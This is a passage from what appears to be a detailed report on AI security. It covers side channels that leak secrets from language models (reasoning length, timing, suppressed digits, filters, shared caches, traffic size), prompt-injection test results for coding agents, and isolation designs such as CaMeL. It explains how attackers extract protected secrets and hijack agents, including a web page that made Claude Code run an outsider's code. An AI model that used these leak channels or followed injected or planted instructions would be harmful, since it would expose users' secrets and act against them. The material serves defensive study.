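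Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not remove it. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers reconstructed a model's likely reasoning from its answers and summaries alone. A small student model scored 76.0 per cent on a mathematics test when trained on the reconstructions, compared with 68.4 per cent when trained only on answers. The researchers did not train a student on the genuine reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much more that would help a competitor.

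The first objection to encryption is that customers cannot read the information about them in a block. Encrypted email hides messages from outsiders but lets the correspondents read them. Here the provider also wants to keep the text from the customer, even though it may contain the customer's passwords. O'Shei adds that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it is often the first sign that a task has gone wrong.

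Providers offer summaries in place of the reasoning, but these can be misleading. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary with the recovered reasoning for a geometry problem. The summary described an orderly calculation, but in the reasoning the model began by recognising the problem and stated the correct answer before doing any work. They report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no rate.

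The full text would not always be much clearer. Willison quotes recovered reasoning in clipped, repetitive fragments that were plainly not written for people to read. But a customer could still recognise a password in such text and remove it before publishing a log.

Considering safety alone, Panfilov and colleagues lean towards giving users the full reasoning, so that many more people could check how models behave, though they see some benefit in letting a model consider harmful material without passing it on. One compromise they suggest is to stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from copying these than the newest models, and customers who use them could see what they were storing.

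## Secrets inferred from length, timing and refusals

A customer who receives an encrypted reasoning block can't read it but can see how long it is. Length is a side channel, a feature of a system's behavior, such as timing or output size, that reveals information the system doesn't state. Language models and the services around them have several side channels, and some reveal a secret even when the model obeys an order never to state it.

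### When the secret changes how much work the model does

An instruction not to state a secret restricts what a model says, but the model can still use the secret while working out its answer. Suppose a sales assistant has a confidential minimum price in its context window. It might reject a very low offer immediately but reason at length about one close to the minimum. Even if both refusals had the same wording, the buyer could learn from the delay which offer was closer.

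Green tested this in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the May 2026 post that also described the replays. The application's instructions contained a one-byte (eight-bit) secret and an order not to reveal it. In each trial, the model reasoned about one bit, and the task took much more work if that bit was 1 than if it was 0. The visible reply was the same either way. Green ran ten trials for each bit position, 80 in all.

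The extra work showed in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time. API customers can observe all three, because OpenAI reports the token count. Chat page users can observe only the response time, but Green found that it gave a very similar signal.

Green published charts of the results but no error rate, and called the test "absurd" because the difference in work was deliberately large. The test therefore shows that the channel exists, but not how well it would work on a longer secret in a real product.

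Green had hoped to use it to extract the providers' own system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, but this failed. Green recovered secrets that an application had put in its instructions, but concluded that the GPT and Claude models had no system prompt from the provider when reached through the API. Green did not test the public chat sites, which do have system prompts.

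An agent can also reveal a secret by how many times it does something. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that repeats a web request a secret number of times. No request contains the secret, but whoever keeps the access log can count the requests. Rules about where data may go would not stop this, so the paper suggests capping the repetitions, combining them into one request or asking the user to confirm.

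### Numbers that a model avoids writing

In Green's test the model was reasoning about the secret, but Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found that a secret can also affect answers to unrelated requests (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026). They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of numbers, and trained other software to infer the secret from the replies.

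Their explanation is that a model told to protect a number tends to leave it out of everything it writes. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) ÷ 10⁻ᴺ,

where N is the number of digits and P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that match the secret. The result is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 if it never appears. Any particular two-digit value has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from 1,000 random ones, so a value that the model never writes stands out.

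| Length of secret | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number correct every time | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | Whole number correct 82 per cent of the time | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 digits | 41 per cent of digits correct, against 10 per cent by guessing | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These are the best results from many combinations of requests and methods. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing about secrets of four or more digits, and open-ended requests got almost nothing out of any model. The attacker also has to know the secret's length and study the same model beforehand. But the attacker only has to see the model's text, so anyone who receives an email written by an assistant could be the attacker.

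Firmer orders sometimes made the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, the software identified 5 per cent of digits, no better than guessing, when the order was one terse line, and 64 per cent when it was a long policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret with every wording tested.

When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers in the context window, they could recover only the protected one, which supports their explanation. The comparison between models supports it less strongly. Models that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more, but this trend came mostly from the gap between the two resistant models and the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did and still leaked more.

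The researchers also tried to infer from routine replies whether the context window contained a particular personal fact, such as a health condition. Their software detected 64 per cent of the facts that were present, but by their figures it also wrongly reported about 32 per cent of those that were absent. A single test is therefore too unreliable to establish anything about a person, and the experiment covered only one invented user.

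### Filters that reveal what they block

A developer might respond by filtering the model's output, but Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a filter can itself become an oracle. They studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data verbatim. If such a system writes a passage, the passage was not in the data, and if it fails to write one that the model would otherwise almost certainly have produced, the passage probably was. Any user can therefore use the filter to test whether the data it protects contains a particular passage. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to adding error messages to a secure encryption system.

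The researchers used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to work out that Copilot's training data was last collected in about October 2021. They also built their own filter for GPT-Neo, a family of freely available models, and put 1,000 private keys in it. The models had not been trained on those keys, so only the filter could leak them. Starting from the standard opening line of such a key file, the researchers recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries.

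Another kind of filter compares each query with earlier ones from all customers, to catch an attacker who spreads an attack over several accounts. A customer whose query is rejected can infer that somebody has already submitted nearly the same thing. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 others, Debenedetti and colleagues correctly identified which images had been submitted. Keeping a separate history for each customer would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by using several accounts.

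Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) later extended the argument to safety filters in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. They showed that an outsider can use a filter's decisions to build a close copy of its rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), however, supports filtering. In its tests, a filter that searched each answer for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed.

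The two results are compatible, because the filters match different amounts of text. The one that leaked private keys stored overlapping sequences of 20 tokens, so an attacker could use it to confirm a key one token at a time. A filter that matches only a complete secret can be used to confirm only a complete guess. A secret of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but a four-digit code has only 10,000. Neither filter would catch Green's leak or a number missing from a list, because the secret never appears in the answer.

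A model's own refusals can leak secrets in the same way if the model responds differently to a correct guess. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, noticed behaviour in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro that could make it such an oracle.

### Fast replies from a shared cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply. Providers save time by keeping the results in a cache and reusing them when a later prompt begins with the same text. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a quick reply that another has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

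Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long prompt of random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers.

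Gu and colleagues measured accuracy by average precision, which was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations.

Confirming that somebody sent a known text is much easier than reading an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not recover other customers' prompts in practice, because one wrong token ruins the match and they could not reliably detect a single extra token. They also could not simply repeat a measurement, because each test prompt goes into the cache. They thought filling in the private details of a known form might be easier.

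*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes three attacks that reconstructed prompts with 100 per cent success, though Gu and colleagues considered the earlier simulated attacks unlikely to work on real services. The 2026 paper traces all three attacks to the cache identifying an entry by its text alone, without recording which customer sent it. Encrypted reasoning blocks lacked the same kind of context binding.

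Providers can keep customers' caches separate only if they can tell the customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between customers who connected directly. When customers connected through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, one customer's prompts could speed up another's. OpenRouter used its own credentials for everyone, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one organisation.

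Response times revealed the cache sharing at Fireworks. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, and every test that returned a count showed sharing. At OpenAI, only 4.8 per cent of requests showed sharing, well below the 50 per cent threshold Fahey had set for a positive result. Fahey still counted OpenAI as positive, which is reasonable because two random prompts would hardly ever match by chance. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

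### The topic of an encrypted conversation

Someone on the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can observe a different side channel. TLS hides the text of a conversation but not its length, since

size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant.

Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so an observer sees a sequence of sizes and delays. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used the sizes to infer the length of each token, then reconstructed replies from those lengths.

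In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify only the topic of a conversation from its encrypted traffic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one to the model under test up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the software on versions of the question that were not in its training data.

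They repeated this for 28 models and scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect classifier. They write that 17 models exceeded 98 per cent, but their results table has 13 at or above that level. The lowest score was 71.2 per cent.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimate that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without a single false alarm. This depends heavily on having had no false alarms in a fairly small test. Even one among all 11,716 unrelated questions would mean 0.85 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. An observer who finds a fifth of the targets would make only 0.2 correct identifications in the same traffic, so the share of correct alarms would fall to

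0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.85) ≈ 19 per cent.

The researchers advise a conservative reading. But a government that could watch the same person for months would still have a useful signal, because repeated alarms about that person are less likely to be accidental.

They tested three defences on models that were particularly hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5 per cent | 92.9 per cent |
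| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 per cent | 94.8 per cent |
| Inserting false pieces | 98.1 per cent | 93.3 per cent |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models. Adding false pieces doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random-length text. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the added text probably kept current methods from being a practical risk, although the classifier still scored above 90 per cent. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

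### Noise, repetition and rate limits

Vaudenay's server gave the same response whenever it received the same message, so an attacker could trust a single response. A model's reasoning varies in length from one run to the next, and network delays add more variation, so the attacker has to repeat each measurement and take the majority result.

Suppose, since Green gave no error rate, that one measurement identifies a bit correctly 80 per cent of the time. With a single measurement per bit, the chance of getting all 128 bits of a key right is less than one in a trillion. With 21 measurements per bit, the majority is wrong only about once in 1,000 bits, and the chance of recovering the whole key rises to 88 per cent. That takes

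128 × 21 = 2,688 queries,

compared with about 2,048 for Vaudenay's attack on a block of the same size. The noisy channel costs little more because each measurement can divide the remaining possibilities in half, which few of Vaudenay's queries do.

At 100 queries an hour, the attack would take about 27 hours. Limiting queries to ten an hour would extend it to 11 days, which helps if the company replaces the key every week but not if it keeps the same key for years.

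Random padding and random delays have a similar effect. If a single measurement is right with probability p, the chance that the majority of n measurements is wrong is at most

e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

If noise halves the attacker's advantage over guessing, p − ½, the attacker therefore needs about four times as many measurements. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model misreads the same bit every time, repeating the measurement does not correct the error.

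How far an attacker can repeat a measurement depends on the channel.

| Channel | Who can observe it | What limits repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | The user | The service's rate limit |
| Numbers missing from answers | Anyone who receives the model's text | How many replies they can obtain |
| Output filter | The user | The service's rate limit |
| Filter that compares all customers' queries | Another customer | The attacker's own queries enter the history |
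| Shared cache | Another customer | The attacker's own prompts enter the cache |
| Size and timing of traffic | Someone on the network | How often the victim discusses the topic |

A rate limit has no effect on the last of these, because the observer sends no queries.

### Which remedies close a channel

Padding closes a length channel completely only if every reply has the same size and takes the same time. Short answers would then be as slow as the longest one, and users could no longer read a reply as the model wrote it. The length of reasoning is harder to hide, because customers pay by the token and could work it out from their bills. Padding also doesn't hide what a reader can infer when a list has a number missing. Fairoze and colleagues did not test length limits or changes to the output, but they argue that to protect a secret, a model would have to write much the same things whatever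 the secret was.

Separate caches stop one customer from detecting another's prompts. Gu and colleagues expect them to preserve most of caching's speed benefit, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. *Mirage* (2026) instead counts the loss of shared openings as a drawback. This loss probably depends on the service and would be greater where many customers use the same long instructions. A provider could also keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies, which would save computing but not the user's time. Delaying only the first word may not be enough if an attacker can time the whole reply, as *Mirage* assumes.

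Giving every refusal the same wording is like returning one error message for every failure, and both can still leak a secret through timing. If the model checks a guess against the secret and takes longer to refuse when the guess is nearly right, an attacker can tell from the delay that the guess was close. The decision to refuse must therefore not depend on the secret.

Green suggests that models may need to check a request against policy before reasoning about it at all, but doubts that this will work well because the check often requires reasoning too. This objection is strongest when the same model does the check with the secret in its context window. A separate checker that never receives the secret cannot leak it, however long it reasons. But it could still approve a request that makes the main model's work depend on the secret. The requests in the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues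 were so ordinary that there would have been no grounds for refusing them.

Keeping secrets out of the context window removes the problem for passwords, keys and other values that the model doesn't need to do its job. Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to put secrets in system prompts. But the secrets exposed by a shared cache or by network traffic are the user's own questions, which the model has to read. Protecting those questions requires separate caches and padded traffic.

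## How far a model's own resistance goes

EchoLeak and Silent Egress both worked because a model followed a stranger's instructions. By the summer of 2026, the best models ignored nearly all such instructions in tests, but security specialists disagree about how much companies can rely on this resistance.

### Why models may always be confusable

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the pessimistic case in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older website flaw in which a visitor types text into a web form and the site's database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate, so the database never runs the text.

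A language model has no place for a barrier between instructions and data. In David C's view, training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, only adds this distinction on top of a technology that does not make it.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they may never fully mitigate prompt injection. They should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the damage with ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. That December, OpenAI also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

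### 720 attempts without a success

Eight months later, Anthropic reported a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which no attack succeeded. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in auto mode it does not ask the developer to approve each action. Software probes scan tool output for hostile instructions, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results and announces that the mode will be turned on for most subscribers from 14 August.

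Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that would have harmed a real user, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

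| Product and models | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 per cent |
| Claude Code with the same models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09 per cent on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83 per cent |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03 per cent |

Anthropic writes that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against its three models, which could mean 720 attempts per model or 240. The percentages suggest 720. The Codex figures match 42 and 137 successes out of 720, and no whole number of successes out of 240 gives 19.03 per cent. The average of 0.09 per cent matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, the total for three models at 720 each.

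The comparison with Codex needs some caution because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Both agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

### How much the surrounding checks contributed

Claude's models resisted nearly all the attacks in this test on their own. Two attacks in 2,160 succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, a difference too small to credit to auto mode's checks. Auto-review made a larger difference to Codex, cutting successful attacks by about 69 per cent.

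The checks mattered much more in a browser test that Anthropic described in July 2026 in the Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. The test used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their flaws, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode |
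|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93 per cent | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70 per cent | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7 per cent | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5 per cent | 0.08 per cent |

Three of these models, including Mythos 5, scored zero with auto mode, but without it nearly three in ten attacks succeeded against Mythos 5. Its score depended almost entirely on auto mode's checks, while Sonnet 5 relied on them little. A developer who builds a product on Mythos 5 without auto mode can't count on the same score.

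The checks can fail too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so its miss rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the two layers. If a model gave in to 4 per cent of attacks and the classifier missed 7 per cent of the resulting actions, only

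0.04 × 0.07 = 0.28 per cent

would succeed. This assumes that the two fail independently. An attacker who makes a harmful action look like a normal part of the task may deceive both at once, so the true rate could be higher.

Anthropic's case for auto mode also rests on a comparison with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and replaced one request for approval with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between them and auto mode is large. This weakens Reddy and Gujral's hope that human approval would stop attacks like EchoLeak. Anthropic still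 advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That may work better than approval did in the test if such requests are rare enough for someone to read each one.

### What zero successes can prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

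p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The answer depends on what counts as an independent attempt. Ten runs of one scenario partly repeat the same experiment, so a cautious reader might count each of the 72 scenarios only once.

| Independent trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million hostile messages, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | About 0.4 per cent | About 4,200 |
| 72 | About 4 per cent | About 41,000 |

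A coding test in the Opus 5 system card suggests that the difference matters. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in

40 × (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰) ≈ 27 scenarios.

Anthropic reports 13 successes, concentrated in particular scenarios. Repeated runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than the same number of different scenarios, so the 0.4 per cent bound is probably too low.

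Both figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent attempts with no successes.

The calculation for a million messages also assumes that they resemble the tested ones. Suppose 71 of 72 kinds of attack never work and the remaining kind always does. The average success rate is 1.4 per cent, but an attacker who discovers the successful kind can use it every time. Willison made this argument in September 2025, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Many agents can also read the same hostile web page, so a service's failures may come all at once.

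### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even if it holds against a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic cites it as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. The attacks in the 720-attempt evaluation were new to the models, but the attackers had tuned them on an older model and had no chance to study auto mode and try again.

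An attacker is more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, later built a benchmark on that work. A single attempt on the benchmark succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

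Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests give the attacker other advantages too. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and many failed attempts may get them noticed. The NCSC's advice to log failed tool calls also relies on failed attempts exposing an attacker. This protection is weaker for a product like Claude Code, which an attacker can install and practise on in private.

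### Willison's doubts and a successful attack

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps. But it had still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison also could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an agent from following a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions to run a second, malicious package. Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

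Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent ran the attacker's code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three of five and four of five. The attack clearly worked more than once, but three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, so the often-repeated "80 per cent" means little.

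The attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) does not contradict the zero in 720, because it was not prompt injection in the usual sense. Willison first called it prompt injection, then added a correction after a reader pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction. The website supplied files that caused the agent to run the attacker's code during its own, reasonable-looking work. Claude had refused to run a program that the site provided. The agent was still a confused deputy, since it used the user's permission to run code that an outsider had chosen.

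In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command. According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The company had acknowledged in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". By late October it was preparing to make the mode the default in most of its Claude apps as well.

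### Low-cost models and flagships

Results for the strongest models are a poor guide to the cheaper ones that companies may prefer for large volumes of routine work. Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit found no default check on the values in tool calls, also reports a comparison of 27 models in which hostile text presented an unauthorized action as required by the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time.

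The two groups' averages differ roughly threefold, but they have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much they depend on which models were sampled. Both groups included models with high rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the action, while GPT-4o mini always did. Mellafe Zuvic inferred the "deployment-tier" label for the low-cost group from price, since companies seldom disclose which models they run.

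These rates measure how often a model attempted a breach. A trial counted if the model wrote an unauthorized tool call or revealed a planted marker, even though the test software kept anything from leaving the test environment. In a real product, the call causes harm only if other software carries it out. Even a model with a rate of 1.0 would do no damage if that software blocked every such call, but a model with a rate of 0.01 could cause a serious loss if it could move money without a check.

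The wording of the attack can matter as much as the model. In 70 paired trials with Gemma 3 12B, a small, freely available model, a crude injection never worked. A company using the formula above would have put the success rate below about 4 per cent, but that bound applies only to the crude injection. When the attacker presented the same action as part of the user's task, the model attempted it 57.1 per cent of the time.

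A company that uses a mix of models also has to consider the weakest one an attacker can reach. Providers learned this when a less guarded sibling model disclosed another model's encrypted reasoning.

### What resistance cannot settle

A model can ignore every injected instruction and still act on false information. Choi and colleagues, whose research Vaughan (2026) summarises in *Agent Data Injection*, report that injected instructions succeed 0.0 to 0.7 per cent of the time across modern agents. They treat planted data as a separate kind of attack, which defences against injected instructions are not designed to stop. If an attacker changes the account number on an invoice, the agent may pay the wrong account while doing what its user asked.

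Harmful requests can also arrive as ordinary assignments. Coding agents often take their tasks from issues, the written requests that people post on a software project's page. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an experiment in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave malicious issues to three coding agents, including Claude Code. In 66.5 per cent of 4,176 runs, the request got past all the agent's guardrails. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages does not help much here, because an issue is where the agent is supposed to find its instructions. A better model might still recognise some of these requests as harmful from their content.

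Often nothing in a request shows that it is unauthorized. An employee who asks for the salary table may type the same words as the payroll manager. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, Claude resisted every injection but retrieved another hotel's data after an ordinary request for a comparison. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant asked for help, as the real owners would have.

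Whether a requester is entitled to something depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who has logged in and what their role allows. An application can copy those facts into the context window, and a capable model will usually apply them correctly, but a persuasive requester can still try to change the model's answer.

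## Designs that keep authority and secrets outside the model

Software outside the model can look up who has logged in and what they may do, and persuasive text doesn't change the answer. The per-call checks described earlier rely on this, but most of them have no record of where a call's values came from. They would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot made only permitted searches and a stranger's email influenced what it did with the results. Newer designs track that influence. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

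### A plan written before anyone reads the document

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that calls the tools and passes results from one call to the next. It finishes the program before any tool runs, so an email or web page can't add a call.

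When a step needs information from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the program calls the quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable whose contents the privileged model never reads.

An attacker can still trick the quarantined model into giving a false answer. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that checks the labels on the call's values. If the check fails, the interpreter refuses the call. CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but the labels describe data and do not grant access, so they are closer to the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues than to the capabilities in Hardy's solution.

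### A document that changes a file's recipient

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to send the draft accounts to the auditor named in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a program with four steps:

1. Read the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model find the auditor's email address in them.
3. Read the draft accounts.
4. Email the accounts to that address.

The manager, the auditor and two colleagues may read the accounts. An attacker has managed to edit the notes.

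| Attacker's change to the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to send the accounts to a second address | Nothing happens, because the program has only one sending step |
| Replaces the auditor's address with the attacker's | The program reaches step 4, but the policy refuses because the attacker may not read the accounts |
| Replaces the auditor's address with a colleague's | The accounts go to the wrong person, who was entitled to read them |

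*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such a policy. It blocks a confidential document from going to an unauthorized recipient, even if the quarantined model took the address from injected text. In the second case, the attacker would receive the accounts without this policy, because the fixed program controls which actions happen but not the values in them.

The policy would also stop a legitimate request if nobody had yet given the auditor access to the accounts. If the manager had typed the auditor's address in the request, the privileged model could have written that address into the program, and nothing in the notes could have changed it.

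### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and its attacks hide instructions in the data the agent reads during a task.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted the benchmark for systems in which one agent passes work to several others. They made 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL protecting each agent. They set no policies, so the test measured only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

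| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 per cent | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.9 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

GPT-5.5 had no room to improve on this test, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work against it. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving that output, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

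CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are turned on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. CaMeL with policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but with GPT-5.2 only 231 of the 432 attacked runs finished.

They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a program for the user's task would never include. The fixed program should defeat those attacks without any policy, which makes the other 47 combinations the harder test. An overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the policies are.

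*SecureClaw* (2026) reports testing CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 29.9 per cent. The paper presents a competing system, which completed 59, and the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so the figure may understate what CaMeL can do. The undefended agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on the original benchmark completed 71 per cent of tasks on average. The two results come from different models, so the gap does not measure how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but the reduction is clearly large.

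### Untrusted text that becomes another agent's request

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, and all three ran CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

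The privileged models of the first two agents never read the instruction. But the coordinating agent included the summary, which still contained the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model trusted the whole request and added a step that emailed the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy has agents send each other instructions and data separately. Written instructions must not contain anything that came from a tool, and data travels in labelled variables that the receiving agent's privileged model does not read. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

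### FIDES and its two kinds of label

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before the data can leave the system or cause an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version.

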